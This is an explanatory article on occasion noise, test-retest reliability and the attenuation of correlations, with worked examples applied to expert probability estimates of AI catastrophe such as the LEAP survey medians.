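# Occasion noise and test-retest reliability in probability estimates of AI catastrophe

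## What is occasion noise, and how does it differ from disagreement and uncertainty?

Occasion noise is variation in one person's answers to the same question on different occasions that no relevant new information explains. For example, a researcher might put the probability that AI will kill more than a tenth of humanity by 2100 at 5% in March and at 12% in April, having learned nothing relevant in between.

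Both answers are subjective probabilities, numbers from 0 to 1 that express how likely a person thinks an event is. There is no series of past AI catastrophes, meaning cases of very large-scale harm caused by AI, from which to calculate a frequency, so people have to use their judgment to estimate the probability. How far anyone can rely on such an estimate depends partly on whether the same person would give the same number again.

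### True score, reliability and validity

Most of the vocabulary comes from mental testing. Lord's *An Approach to Mental Test Theory* starts from the fact that an examinee's score could have been different with other guesses, calmer nerves or a better night's sleep. The true score is the average answer a person would give if asked many times, independently and with the same information. The researcher who says 5% and then 12% might have a true score of 8% or 9%, though two answers are too few to settle it. A true score need not be correct. Someone whose answers average 9% has a true score of 9% even if the evidence supports 1%. The standard error of measurement is the standard deviation of a person's answers around their true score.

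Reliability compares this scatter with the differences between people. Borsboom and Molenaar (2015), in *Psychometrics*, give the accepted definition, which is the ratio of true-score variance to observed-score variance. One way to estimate it is to ask the same people the same questions twice and correlate the two sets of answers, which gives test-retest reliability. Suppose a group's true scores have a standard deviation of 10 percentage points, and each member's answers scatter around their true score with a standard deviation of 5. The variances are 100 and 25, so reliability is 100/125, or 0.8. In a group whose true scores have a standard deviation of only 5 points, the same scatter gives 25/50, or 0.5, even though its members are just as consistent. Reliability therefore describes a set of answers from a particular population, and a high figure can result as much from disagreement within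 the group as from its members' consistency.

Validity is how closely answers track the thing they are meant to measure. Borsboom and Molenaar call it the most problematic concept in their field. A probability of catastrophe shows why, because it could be meant to measure either what the person believes or what the evidence supports, and an estimate can accurately reflect a belief and still be a poor guide to the world. Random error damages validity in either sense because it weakens the correlation between the answers and anything else (an effect called attenuation), which limits how valid they can be. Stability is a separate property, the degree to which people's true scores keep their order over time. True scores can shift for good reasons even when the measurement is precise.

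### Level, pattern and occasion noise

The term "occasion noise" comes from *Noise: A Flaw in Human Judgment* (2021), by the psychologist Daniel Kahneman, the management scholar Olivier Sibony and the legal scholar Cass Sunstein. They define noise as unwanted variability in judgments and distinguish three kinds. Imagine that Ana and Ben each estimate the probabilities of an AI catastrophe and a catastrophic pandemic many times. Ana's answers average 14% for AI and 6% for the pandemic, while Ben's average 2% and 6%. Ana's average across both questions is 6 points higher than Ben's, and this difference is level noise. The gap is 12 points on AI and zero on the pandemic, so they also respond differently to particular cases, which is pattern noise. Occasion noise is variation in one person's answers to the same question, such as Ana giving 9% for AI one week and 19% the next.

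In the book's accounting occasion noise is a part of pattern noise, and the squares add up:

- (system noise)² = (level noise)² + (pattern noise)²
- (pattern noise)² = (stable pattern noise)² + (occasion noise)²

*Noise is an underrecognized problem in medical decision making* (Dlugos, Mazwi and colleagues, 2025) gives examples of stable pattern noise and occasion noise. A doctor who once missed a serious diagnosis in a farmer now sends every farmer with chest pain for an angiogram. This is stable pattern noise, and it will recur with the next farmer. The same doctor, running late at the end of a clinic, tells another patient with chest pain that it is a muscle strain, which is occasion noise. If a survey puts each question to each person only once, researchers cannot separate the two, because each answer contains both.

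It is debatable whether the stable part should be called "noise". In *“Noise” and Social Judgment Theory*, Doherty, Stewart and Holzworth (2021), who work in a research tradition that has studied inconsistent judgment since the 1950s, call it a person's "judgment policy". They argue that it reflects goals, values, training and experience, and often an honest difference of opinion. This objection is especially strong for AI catastrophe, because Kahneman and his co-authors had in mind organisations that want consistent judgments, such as an insurer whose underwriters should all quote similar premiums. Experts on AI have no such obligation to agree. But the objection doesn't apply to occasion noise, because even if Ana and Ben can each defend their own number, Ana cannot defend both 9% and 19% on the same evidence.

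The book gives more attention to differences between people. Kahneman told Nesterak, in *A Conversation with Daniel Kahneman About ‘Noise’*, that noise within one person exists and is "very confusing", but that he and his co-authors were really interested in system noise. Kahneman, Sibony and Sunstein do give an example of noise within one person in *Noise and the Two Kinds of Error*, an extract from the book. They report that when software developers estimated on two separate days how long the same task would take, their figures differed by 71% on average.

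Whether a changed judgment counts as occasion noise depends on what the person learned between the two occasions. An article in The Conversation, based on an interview with Kahneman, gives the example of a fingerprint analyst who sees only the print and finds a match on one occasion but an inconclusive result on another, which is noise. If the analyst changes the verdict after hearing that ballistics evidence points elsewhere, Kahneman classes the change as bias, because outside information has influenced the judgment. For a forecaster, however, much outside information about AI is relevant, and a change based on that relevant information is learning rather than noise or bias.

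### How noise adds to error

Noise and bias contribute to error on equal terms. For any set of judgments of the same quantity,

mean squared error = bias² + noise variance,

where bias is the average error and noise variance is the average squared distance of the judgments from their own mean. Suppose a researcher answers one question on four occasions with 5%, 12%, 6% and 13%, and assume for the sake of the arithmetic that the evidence supports 8%. The answers average 9%, so the bias is 1 percentage point. They lie 4, 3, 3 and 4 points from that average, and the squares (16, 9, 9 and 16) have a mean of 12.5, which is the noise variance. Measured from 8% instead, the errors are −3, 4, −2 and 5. Their squares have a mean of 13.5, and that equals 1² + 12.5.

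Nearly all of this researcher's error is noise. A colleague who answered 11.7% every time would have no noise but about as much error, all of it from bias. The researcher's random errors nearly cancel out across the four answers, but that doesn't help a reader who sees only one of them in a survey or newspaper.

That reader also cannot detect the problem from a single answer such as "12%". Kahneman stressed to Nesterak that it makes no sense to blame noise for the error in one particular judgment, because noise is a statistical property of a set of judgments.

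### Uncertainty, ranges and disagreement

A probability near 50% expresses uncertainty about the event, not noise in the estimate. Someone asked repeatedly for the chance that a fair coin lands heads will say 50% every time. Someone who says 1% on one occasion and 4% on another is fairly confident both times that the event will not happen, but the two estimates differ by a factor of four.

People can also be unsure of their own number. A forecaster might offer 10% and add that anything from 2% to 30% would be defensible. The forecaster gives that range at one sitting, and it may be wider or narrower than the spread of their estimates over ten separate sittings. The statistical term "within-forecaster" can lead readers to confuse the two. *Forecasting the Economic Effects of AI* (Karger, Kuusela and colleagues, 2026) uses a variance decomposition to show that experts disagree mainly because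 they have different beliefs about what highly capable AI would do to the economy, and less because they have different views of how fast AI will progress. In decompositions of this type, the "within-forecaster" share measures the width of the distributions that people state, not whether they would state the same ones next month.

Disagreement between people is a poor measure of either kind of doubt. Economists have argued since the 1980s over whether the spread of forecasts measures forecasters' uncertainty, and *Information Divergence and Endogenous Evolution of Asymmetric Information* (2026) presents a model in which spread and uncertainty move in opposite directions. Forecasters in the model observe a changing quantity at different times. As everyone's information ages, with the age gap between them held fixed, their forecasts move towards the same long-run average, even though each forecaster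 has more reason to be unsure. A tight cluster of expert estimates may therefore reflect little more than a shared fallback.

The confusion can run the other way too, because occasion noise looks like disagreement. Doherty and colleagues give an approximate formula for the correlation between two people's judgments of the same cases:

agreement ≈ G × R₁ × R₂

G is the correlation between the systematic parts of their judgments, and R₁ and R₂ measure how consistently each person applies their own policy. If two people have identical policies (G = 1) and a consistency of 0.7 each, their judgments will correlate at only 0.49. In a study of 16 insurance managers who judged files using 66 pieces of information, consistency ranged from 0.45 to 0.70. These values probably overstate the noise somewhat, because R comes from a statistical model of each manager, usually a linear one, and any stable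 habit the model misses counts as inconsistency. Even so, two people may argue at length over a difference that would have disappeared or reversed if they had answered on another day.

### What an estimate of AI catastrophe looks like

The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel (LEAP) is a survey that the Forecasting Research Institute has repeated since 2025 with AI experts, members of the public and superforecasters (generalists selected for a strong record on short-range questions). Its ninth wave ran from 19 May to 10 June 2026. According to the institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* (2026), panellists estimated the probability of an AI-caused catastrophe that kills more than 10% of humanity within five years, measured against the population at the start of those five years. They gave estimates for a slow scenario, in which AI is only a capable assistant to human workers, and a rapid one,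 in which AI can match or surpass the best humans across cognitive and physical tasks by 2030.

| Experts' median probability | by 2030 | by 2050 | by 2100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Slow AI progress | 0.08% | 1% | 2% |
| Rapid AI progress | 1% | 5% | 10% |

These figures depend heavily on the threshold. For a much smaller event, in which AI causes at least 50 deaths or $100 billion in damage by 2050, the same panel's median expert gave 62%. Other surveys use "catastrophic" for something in between. A study covered in Axios' *These 5 AI risks have the highest potential for catastrophe* (2026) defined it as more than a million deaths, more than $100 billion in losses or "civilizational-scale intangible impacts", and its experts put several individual risks above 20% within five years. If someone answers 5% to one of these questions and 60% to another, the difference isn't evidence of noise, because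 the questions are about different events.

Percentage points can also make large relative changes in small probabilities look minor. Going from 0.08% to 1% adds less than one percentage point but multiplies the estimated risk more than twelvefold. Log-odds, the natural logarithm of p/(1−p), show such changes more clearly. In log-odds, 0.08% is −7.13 and 1% is −4.60, a change of 2.5, while going from 5% to 10% is a change of only 0.75. The researcher who went from 5% in March to 12% in April moved by 0.95, whereas a seven-point move from 50% to 57% would have been a change of 0.28.

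That researcher's seven points are nearly as large as the difference between the expert medians for slow and rapid progress by 2100. A single answer from one expert could therefore land near either median by chance. This doesn't discredit the medians, because a median over many experts is steadier than any single answer. We can't tell from the ninth wave alone how often this happens, and LEAP had only just begun to repeat questions. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* describes the first repetition, in the eighth wave, of a question about AI's impact on society by 2040.

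### Why repeatability matters when nobody can check the answer

Repeatability matters little when judging a weather forecaster, because a few hundred forecasts can be checked against whether it rained. Estimates of AI catastrophe will have no such record for a long time. The forecasts for 2100 have more than seventy years to run. Half of the LEAP figures will never be tested, since AI progress up to 2030 cannot be both slow and rapid. If the century passes without a catastrophe, that will barely favour an estimate of 2% over one of 10%, because that outcome was likely under both. Medicine has the same difficulty on a smaller scale. Dlugos and colleagues point out that a doctor who judges one treatment better than another never sees what the alternative would have done for that patient.

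Noise can be studied without knowing the right answer. Kahneman and colleagues compare this to looking at a shooting target from behind, where an observer can see how scattered the shots are but not whether they hit the bull's-eye. In one of the surveys that Dlugos and colleagues review, surgeons gave opinions on the same 19 test cases at different times, so their consistency could be measured without knowing which patients should have had an operation. Between 20% and 29% of the answers changed for 8 of the cases, and 30% or more changed for another 4.

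Repeatability is thus one of the few properties of a catastrophe estimate that anyone can test now. Another is coherence, which requires that a person's probability of an AI catastrophe not exceed their probability of a catastrophe from any cause. Passing such tests proves little, since a forecaster who answers 12% every month may be wrong every month, but failing one reveals an error. The researcher's answers in March and April were seven points apart on the same evidence, so at least one of them was off by 3.5 points or more from whatever number that evidence supported.

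## How does unreliability limit what an estimate can tell us?

Random error limits how strongly people's answers can correlate with anything else, including what they know, what they think about related questions and what eventually happens. Researchers can calculate this limit from reliability alone.

The psychologist Charles Spearman published the idea in 1904. According to Traub's *Classical Test Theory in Historical Perspective*, Spearman had found that independent measurements of the same person's ability varied at random from one trial to the next. He saw that this variation must weaken any correlation between ability and something else, and he calculated by how much.

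### Deriving the ceiling

The derivation is easiest to follow when the source of the error is obvious. A textbook chapter, *Classical Test Theory and the Measurement of Reliability*, uses the example of students who flip a coin before stating their age. If it lands heads they add a year, and if it lands tails they subtract one. Every stated age is wrong, but the errors cancel out over many flips. In general,

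answer = true score + error.

The coin lands the same way for old and young students, so the errors are uncorrelated with the true scores and the variances simply add up:

variance of answers = variance of true scores + variance of errors.

Each error is one year up or down, so the error variance is 1. If the students' real ages have a standard deviation of 2 years, their variance is 4, and the variance of their stated ages is 4 + 1 = 5. Reliability is then 4/5, or 0.8.

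A correlation is the covariance of two quantities (the average product of their deviations from their means) divided by the product of their standard deviations. The coin adds nothing to the covariance between stated and real ages, so that covariance equals the variance of the real ages, 4. The standard deviations are √5 and 2, so the correlation is 4/(2√5) = 0.89, which is the square root of the reliability, 0.8. In general, the correlation between answers and their true scores is the square root of the answers' reliability.

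Now take a second variable with random errors of its own, such as the students' heights measured with a loose tape. Neither set of errors affects the covariance between stated age and measured height, but both increase the standard deviations by which it is divided. The result is

observed correlation = true correlation × √(reliability₁ × reliability₂).

This is the attenuation formula, for which *A standard for test reliability in group research* cites Spearman and the standard text, Lord and Novick's *Statistical Theories of Mental Test Scores* (1968). Since no true correlation can exceed 1, no observed correlation can exceed the square-root term. For example, *Can Beauty be Measured with Photos?*, a meta-analysis of attractiveness ratings from still and moving images, uses a retest reliability of 0.73 for both kinds of rating. Even if the two kinds measured the same thing, they would correlate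 at only 0.73.

If the second variable contains no error, its reliability is 1 and validity can be at most the square root of the answers' reliability. A reliability of 0.74 therefore limits validity to 0.86, and 0.50 limits it to 0.71.

These are upper limits, and actual validity may be far lower. One reason is that events depend partly on chance. Suppose a forecaster faces many questions, half about events with a 10% chance and half about events with a 30% chance, and gives exactly the right probability every time. Those answers would correlate with outcomes at only 0.25, because most events in both groups would not occur. Noise that reduced the forecaster's reliability to 0.74 would reduce this correlation to 0.22.

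Unreliability weakens observed correlations most when reliability is low. If experts' true scores for the risk of an AI catastrophe had a correlation of 0.40 with their years in the field, a survey would find a correlation of 0.28 at a reliability of 0.5, 0.36 at 0.8 and 0.38 at 0.9. *A standard for test reliability in group research* finds little to gain from raising reliability beyond 0.80, and points out that researchers who only want to test whether an effect exists can compensate for noise by recruiting more people. But an early textbook, *An Introduction to the theory of statistics*, warns that more observations alone will not close the gap between the observed and the true correlation. At a reliability of 0.5, a survey of 10,000 experts would give a precise estimate of about 0.28, still well below the true correlation of 0.40.

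### When errors are correlated

The derivation assumes that errors average zero for each person and are uncorrelated with true scores. Both conditions hold by definition, because the true score is the person's own long-run average. Lord and Novick explain that average with a thought experiment in which someone repeatedly asks a man whether he favours the United Nations, and erases his memory of each answer before asking again.

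The derivation also needs the errors in one variable to be unrelated to the other variable and its errors. Traub calls this independence a crucial assumption of the theory, and it can easily fail. If the errors in two sets of answers correlate with each other, the formula gains a second term:

observed correlation = true correlation × √(r₁ × r₂) + error correlation × √((1 − r₁) × (1 − r₂)),

where r₁ and r₂ are the two reliabilities. Suppose a survey asks experts at one sitting for the probability of an AI catastrophe and for their support for a pause in AI development, and that both answers have a reliability of 0.5. The ceiling should be 0.5. But some of the experts are in a gloomy mood that day, which pushes both answers up, and the errors correlate at 0.6. That adds 0.3 to the observed correlation. If the true correlation were perfect, the survey would show 0.8, well above the ceiling.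 If it were zero, the survey would still show 0.3, and a reader might conclude that fear of catastrophe drives support for a pause.

William Brown objected in 1910 that errors of measurement are not random, and three years later he reported data that he thought proved it. According to Traub, Spearman answered that if errors are linked, as they would be if someone were ill while taking both tests, the investigator should design a better experiment. For the survey of experts, this would mean asking the two questions on different days.

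A correlation can exceed the ceiling even when the second variable is an outcome that everyone can observe without error. Suppose some forecasters read a useful report just before answering and have forgotten it by the retest. In a retest study, the change in their answers counts as error, even though the report made their first answers more accurate. With a reliability of 0.5, the ceiling is 0.71. If true scores correlate at 0.9 with the outcomes and these supposed errors correlate at 0.3 with them, the answers will correlate with the outcomes at 0.85. Such changes are not occasion noise, which by definition has no relevant information behind it, but a coefficient from an actual retest study may still include them as error.

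### Correcting for attenuation

Researchers who know the reliabilities can run the formula backwards:

true correlation = observed correlation / √(reliability₁ × reliability₂).

Spearman used this correction to challenge the statistician Karl Pearson, who had found a correlation of about 0.5 between brothers in both mental and physical characteristics. Using reliability figures from his own work, Spearman raised the correlation for mental ability to 0.8. In a furious reply quoted by Traub, Pearson called the formula "clearly wrong" because it could produce correlations above 1. He added that Spearman must have employed very incompetent observers if two of them could agree with a correlation of only 0.22. Spearman published a proof of the formula in 1907, and in 1910 he explained that values above 1 result from sampling error and that investigators should set them to 1.

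The algebra is correct, but Pearson had noticed a real weakness. *Why many studies of individual differences with inhibition tasks may not localize correlations* describes a simulation, based on realistic values from psychological tasks, in which the true correlation was 0.80 but the corrected estimates ranged from 0.38 to 1.72. The result also depends on which reliability estimate is used, and an estimate that is too low makes the corrected correlation too high. In the meta-analysis of attractiveness, the observed correlation between ratings of still and moving images was 0.70. Correcting it with the retest reliability of 0.73 gives 0.96, while using a different reliability estimate, 0.84, gives 0.83.

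Correcting a correlation for unreliability is of little help to someone who has to use the estimates. A psychologist can use the correction to estimate how closely experts' underlying beliefs are related to their experience or politics. But a minister reading the survey has only the experts' answers, not their true scores, and the correction doesn't make those answers more informative.

### The limit in bits

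The ceiling can also be stated in bits of information, without choosing a variable to correlate the answers with. One bit is the information needed to settle a yes-or-no question when both answers are equally likely. For normally distributed quantities, halving the standard deviation of a reader's uncertainty takes one bit.

Before hearing an expert's answer, the reader knows only how true scores are spread across experts in general. Hearing the answer multiplies the standard deviation of this uncertainty by √(1 − reliability). So if true scores and errors are both normal, the answer carries

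−½ × log₂(1 − reliability)

bits about the expert's true score. At a reliability of 0.74 the standard deviation falls to 51% of what it was, and the answer carries about 0.97 bits. At 0.50 it carries half a bit, and at 0.90 it carries 1.66.

One bit of information is roughly enough to sort experts into a higher and a lower half, with some mistakes, which is much less precision than a figure like 12% suggests. At a reliability of 0.74, an expert's answer and true score fall on the same side of the group's median 83% of the time. At 0.50, they do so 75% of the time, compared with 50% by chance.

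An expert's answer also cannot carry more information about the world than it carries about the expert's true score (their long-run average answer), as long as what the expert knows affects the answer only through that score. Information theorists call this the data processing inequality. The condition fails for the forecasters who read a report and then forgot it, because some of what they knew on the first occasion affected their answers without going through their long-run average.

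Normality matters here, although the ceiling on correlation does not depend on it. The Carnegie Foundation's *A Little Test Theory* describes the usual assumption that a person's scores are normally distributed around the true score, with lucky guesses and lapses of attention balancing out in the long run. Small probabilities expressed as percentages violate this assumption, because someone with a true score of 1% can be several points too high but never more than one point too low. Log-odds have no such floor, so the formula suits them better.

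For a single yes-or-no event, the limit of 0.97 bits is less restrictive than it seems. If an event has a 5% chance, learning for certain whether it will happen provides only 0.29 bits on average, so an expert's answer could fall well short of 0.97 bits and still, in principle, contain everything there was to know about that event. The limit matters more for graded questions, such as how strong the expert thinks the evidence is or whether one expert is more worried than another.

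### One event has only one outcome

Calculating a correlation requires variation in both variables. If 200 experts estimate the probability of an AI catastrophe by 2100, all 200 estimates will have the same outcome, so the correlation between estimates and outcomes cannot be calculated, even after 2100. Reliability, the ratio of true-score variance to total variance, has a similar problem. One person's true score for one question is a single number with no variance, so the ratio is zero however consistent the person is.

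Any reliability coefficient for estimates of catastrophe therefore refers to a larger set of answers, and it means little unless the reader knows which set. The set may contain different people's answers to one question, or one person's answers to different questions, scenarios or dates. In every row of the table below, the person answering has a standard error of measurement of 0.5 in log-odds. The spreads of true scores are invented for illustration, except that the two scenarios use the median LEAP expert's 2% and 10% for slow and rapid AI progress by 2100.

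| Answers compared | Standard deviation of true scores (log-odds) | Reliability |
|---|---|---|
| Many questions, from remote possibilities to near-certainties | 3.0 | 0.97 |
| Many people, one question | 1.5 | 0.90 |
| One person, slow and rapid scenarios | 0.85 | 0.74 |
| One person, one question, successive months | 0.2 | 0.14 |

The coefficient of 0.97 would show that the person can tell likely events from unlikely ones, but it would give no reason to take a change between their March and April answers seriously, because the reliability for that comparison is 0.14. For this reason, *Classical Test Theory and the Measurement of Reliability* advises against speaking of "the" reliability of a measure and recommends asking which source of variation one wants to generalise over. Brennan (2003) makes a related point about generalizability theory, which extends test theory by separating the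 sources of inconsistency in scores. In *Coefficients and Indices in Generalizability Theory*, he writes that coefficients almost always need additional information to support them, especially about error variances.

For a single event, the error variance is what remains. Let q be the probability that the evidence supports and t the person's true score. If the noise is unrelated to the outcome, the expected squared difference between the person's answer and the outcome (1 if the event happens, 0 if it doesn't) is

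q(1 − q) + (t − q)² + noise variance.

The first term is due to chance and would remain even with a perfect estimate. The researcher in the earlier example gave four answers that averaged 9% when the evidence supported 8%, with a noise variance of 12.5 squared percentage points. In probability units, chance contributes 0.0736, bias 0.0001 and noise 0.00125. Noise makes up less than 2% of the total, but 93% of the part that a better estimate could remove.

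We would therefore also learn almost nothing about this researcher's noise from the outcome, even if it came tomorrow. Asking the question again is much more informative. The difference between two answers contains the noise of both, so its variance is twice the noise variance, and dividing the standard deviation of such differences by √2 gives the standard error of measurement. The researcher's answers of 5% in March and 12% in April differ by 0.95 in log-odds, which suggests a standard error of about 0.67, but a single pair of answers is very weak evidence for that figure. A survey that repeats the question to several hundred people can provide a much firmer average, though some people's answers will be noisier than others'.

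### A 12% estimate and a 10% threshold

Suppose a government will take a costly precaution if its adviser puts the probability of a particular AI catastrophe at 10% or more. The adviser says 12%. The adviser's standard error of measurement is 0.5 in log-odds, and for now nobody has other information about what the adviser thinks.

In log-odds, 12% is −1.99 and the threshold is −2.20, so the answer is 0.20 above the threshold. The adviser's true score could easily be 0.5 higher or lower than the answer, a range of 7.6% to 18%. The chance that the true score is below the threshold is 34%.

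If the government asked the adviser again, the second answer would be even less certain than the true score, because it would contain new noise. Its standard deviation around the first answer is 0.5 × √2, or 0.71. The threshold is 0.29 of these standard deviations below the first answer, so under a normal distribution the second answer would fall below 10% about 39% of the time. In those cases the government would drop the precaution, even though the evidence had not changed.

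Moving the answer a little further from the threshold doesn't help much. The adviser would have to say at least 26%, or at most 3.4%, for the chance of a second answer on the other side of the threshold to fall to one in twenty. The experts' medians of 5% by 2050 and 10% by 2100 under rapid AI progress both lie between those figures. A single adviser with this amount of noise who gave either median could not tell whether their own opinion was above or below a 10% threshold.

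However, the figure of 39% overstates the practical damage. Suppose the precaution costs 10 units and would prevent a catastrophe costing 100, so the threshold for acting is 10%. If the evidence supports 12%, failing to act loses only 2 units on average. If the evidence supports 30%, failing to act loses 20 units on average, but an adviser whose true score was also 30% would say less than 10% in fewer than one answer out of 200. Noise changes decisions most often when the two options are almost equally good. It does more harm when a rule turns a small difference in the estimate into a large difference in the loss, for example if a law allows the precaution only above 10% and the catastrophe would cost far more than legislators assumed.

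### Shrinkage towards the group mean

The calculation so far treats the adviser's 12% as the best guess of the adviser's true score. If we know what similar people usually say, it isn't. An answer that is high for its group is more likely to contain a positive error than a negative one, so the true score probably lies closer to the group's average. The best estimate is

group mean + reliability × (answer − group mean).

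Suppose the adviser belongs to a group whose answers have a mean of −2.94 in log-odds, which corresponds to 5%, and a reliability of 0.74 with the same standard error of 0.5. The answer of 12% is 0.95 above that mean in log-odds. Multiplying 0.95 by 0.74 gives 0.70, which puts the estimated true score at −2.24, or 9.6%. The best estimate of the adviser's opinion is therefore below the 10% threshold, even though the answer was above it. The chance that a second answer would fall below 10% rises from 39% to 53%.

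By the same arithmetic, people from this group who say 12% in one survey will centre on 9.6% in the next, even if none of them has changed their mind. People who start well below the mean will tend to move up. A researcher who looked only at the most worried respondents could mistake the fall in their estimates for growing reassurance.

The estimate also depends on the choice of group. If the adviser came from a group whose mean corresponded to 20%, with the same reliability and noise, the estimated true score would be 14%, and only 29% of second answers would fall below the threshold. For someone who is both a machine-learning researcher and a campaigner for AI safety, it may be unclear which average to use. An unusual answer can also have good reasons behind it. If the government has several earlier answers from the same adviser, it should rely more on those and less on the group.

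Shrinkage in this sense is a way to estimate what the adviser thinks, and it doesn't require assuming that the group is right. A government might also lower its own estimate because most other advisers are less worried, but that would be a judgment about whom to believe, which the government would have to make even if every adviser were perfectly consistent.

### Stubbornness, memory and narrow ranges

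A forecaster can easily be reliable by repeating the same number, so reliability may be worth very little. Suppose the evidence supports 3%, but a forecaster settled on 12% years ago and has repeated it ever since. Their squared error is 81 squared percentage points every time. A forecaster whose answers vary around an average of 3%, with a standard deviation of 3 points, is a much better guide because their expected squared error is 9.

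The objection is correct, but it doesn't affect the ceiling. Reliability limits how valid an estimate can be, but doesn't make it valid. It would therefore be a mistake to choose advisers for their consistency. It would also be a mistake to show survey respondents their previous answers and encourage them to stick to them, because this would raise the reliability coefficient without bringing the answers closer to the truth.

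Memory can have the same effect without anyone intending it. The test theorist Truman Kelley warned in 1923 against estimating reliability by simply repeating a test, because remembering the first test makes the errors on the two occasions alike. G. Frederic Kuder and Marion Richardson repeated the warning in 1937 and added that a longer interval doesn't solve the problem, because people then change by different amounts. Traub reports both arguments. The warning about memory applies especially to a probability of catastrophe, because one number is far easier to remember than the answers to a fifty-item test. If the errors on two occasions correlate at 0.4, answers with a reliability of 0.5 will show a retest correlation of 0.7, and the ceiling on validity will appear to be 0.84 when it should be 0.71.

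Public commitment can have a stronger effect than memory. An AI researcher who says 10% in an interview, but might as easily have said 5% or 20% that day, may defend 10% for years afterwards. Chance variation on one day would then become a stable difference between this researcher and others. Statistics alone cannot determine whether that difference is part of the true score. *A Test Can Have Multiple Reliabilities* explains that, for any set of scores, true scores can be defined in some way that leaves the errors uncorrelated. One definition of the researcher's true score includes the commitment and yields a high reliability. Another, based on Lord and Novick's brainwashing thought experiment, excludes the commitment and yields a lower reliability. The lower figure is the relevant one for someone who wants to know what the researcher would conclude from the evidence.

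Retest coefficients can also understate reliability. If people's true scores change by different amounts between two tests, the correlation falls even when each answer is precise. *Classical Test Theory and the Measurement of Reliability* describes a study in which a measure of tense arousal had a reliability of 0.65 at any one moment but a correlation of only 0.28 over 30 minutes, because moods change quickly. A ceiling based on 0.28 would understate how well the measure captured momentary mood. A change of the same size for everyone doesn't affect the correlation. If every expert on a panel doubled their odds of catastrophe between two surveys, the retest correlation in log-odds would be 1.

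A narrow range of true scores also lowers reliability, even when noise stays the same. Psychologists call an extreme form of this the reliability paradox, after Hedge, Powell and Sumner's *The reliability paradox* (2017). In the Stroop task, for example, people name the ink colour of a word, and they find blue ink harder to name when the word is "red". *Reliability and statistical power* notes that researchers can demonstrate this effect even in small samples, but its test-retest reliability is often low. Experimenters chose such tasks because they work on nearly everyone, and if nearly everyone shows a similar effect, there is little true variance to distinguish them. *Are we capturing individual differences?* concludes that low test-retest reliability is not the same as low validity, since these tasks detect the effects they are meant to detect, though they are unsuitable for comparing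 individuals.

Estimates of AI catastrophe could show the same pattern. Suppose 100 experts answer for both slow and rapid AI progress, and their true scores are on average 1.7 higher in log-odds for rapid progress, which is the distance from 2% to 10%. The true gap varies between experts with a standard deviation of 0.5, and the noise in each answer also has a standard deviation of 0.5. The gap between two answers contains the noise of both, so the reliability of the gaps is 0.25/(0.25 + 0.25 + 0.25), or 0.33. Even so, about 97 of the 100 experts would give the higher number for rapid progress. A researcher could safely report that experts expect rapid progress to be more dangerous, but could not say with any confidence which experts see the largest difference in risk between slow and rapid progress.

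## How closely do people repeat their own probability judgments?

When students answer the same general-knowledge questions twice, at least a week apart, their two sets of probabilities correlate at about 0.7. Members of a Dutch panel twice estimated their own chances of survival, usually within the same month, and their answers correlated at between 0.5 and 0.7. Researchers have retested far fewer experts, and the results range from close agreement to almost no agreement.

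### General-knowledge questions

Whitcomb and colleagues (1993) wrote in *An evaluation of the reliability of probability judgments across response modes* that nobody had yet studied the reliability of probability judgments comprehensively. They recruited 42 students for three sessions at least a week apart and gave them repeated blocks of 25 general-knowledge questions. The students stated their confidence as a numerical probability, as a slice of a pie diagram, and as odds (3 to 1 means 75%).

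For the three formats, the mean correlations between first and repeated answers were 0.741, 0.694 and 0.737, and the mean absolute differences were 0.080, 0.085 and 0.067. A student who first said 80% might typically say 72% or 88% on the repeat. Whitcomb and colleagues concluded that the students judged probabilities reliably in every format.

A difference of 0.08 is larger than it looks, because the students could only give probabilities between 0.5 and 1. They used a half-range scale, which meant picking the likelier of two answers and then stating the probability that it was correct. Two numbers drawn uniformly at random from that range would differ by 0.167 on average, about twice as much as the students' answers did.

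The half-range scale also lowers the correlation. For example, if a student's true scores average 0.72 with a standard deviation of 0.12, and the student's answers scatter around them with a standard deviation of 0.07, the expected retest correlation is 0.75. Suppose the same student instead used the full scale from 0 to 1 to judge answers picked by someone else, half of which the student would have rejected. For the rejected half, a true score of 0.72 would become 0.28. The true scores would then cover a much wider range, so the same noise would give a correlation of 0.93.

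The half-range scale can make people look too consistent. A student who is 60% sure that the Danube is longer than the Rhine, and a week later is 60% sure that the Rhine is longer, has given the same number twice, even though their probability that the Danube is longer has fallen from 60% to 40%.

### Selection and pooling in earlier experiments

Whitcomb and colleagues also reviewed earlier experiments. Peterson's subjects had a mean retest correlation of 0.72, close to that of the 42 students, but individual correlations ranged from 0.53 to 0.91. Noise makes up 47% of the variance in answers at a correlation of 0.53 and 9% at 0.91. Some of this variation between people may be due to chance, since a correlation over a few dozen questions is imprecise. With 25 questions, a person whose underlying correlation is 0.72 has a 95% chance of a measured correlation between 0.45 and 0.87.

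Goodman obtained a higher mean correlation, 0.883. A wider spread of questions or a longer scale can raise a correlation by that much, so Goodman's subjects weren't necessarily less noisy.

Beach reported results for only the 15 most consistent of 36 subjects, so the results overstate how consistent people are in general. Even if all 36 had been equally consistent, with an underlying correlation of 0.70 over 25 questions, the 15 with the highest observed correlations would have averaged about 0.79 by chance. Real differences in consistency between subjects would increase the overstatement.

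Pooling everyone's answers into a single correlation can also inflate the figures, because it counts stable differences between people as consistency. If the variance of each person's true scores across questions is 1, the noise variance is 1, and the variance between people's average answers is 2, then each person's own retest correlation is 1/(1 + 1), or 0.5, while the pooled correlation is (1 + 2)/(1 + 2 + 1), or 0.75.

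Averaging people's answers before correlating them has an even stronger effect. If 42 people have the same true scores and each has a retest correlation of 0.5, their average answers will correlate at 0.98 across occasions, because most of the noise cancels. A survey's averages can therefore be almost identical in two successive rounds even if individual respondents don't repeat their own answers closely.

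### Correlation, absolute difference and agreement

Whitcomb and colleagues found a small but statistically significant decrease in the students' probabilities over the three sessions and linked it to a decline in overconfidence. A correlation cannot show such a decrease if everyone's probabilities fall equally.

For example, three experts might put the probability of an event at 5%, 10% and 15%, and a month later at 15%, 20% and 25%. The correlation between the two sets of answers is 1, but the mean absolute difference is 10 percentage points. An intraclass correlation counts this change as error if the researcher uses the version that measures absolute agreement. That version divides the variance between people by the total variance, which includes the variance between occasions. Here the variance is 25 between people and 50 between occasions, so the coefficient is 25/75, or 0.33.

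Absolute differences also have a weakness because they ignore how much people differ from one another. If everyone on a panel says 1% or 2%, no two answers can be more than a percentage point apart, and the panel will look consistent even if each member picks between the two numbers by tossing a coin. The choice of measure can also change the ranking of formats. Among the students, the format with the smallest mean difference (0.067) had a slightly lower correlation than the format with a mean difference of 0.080.

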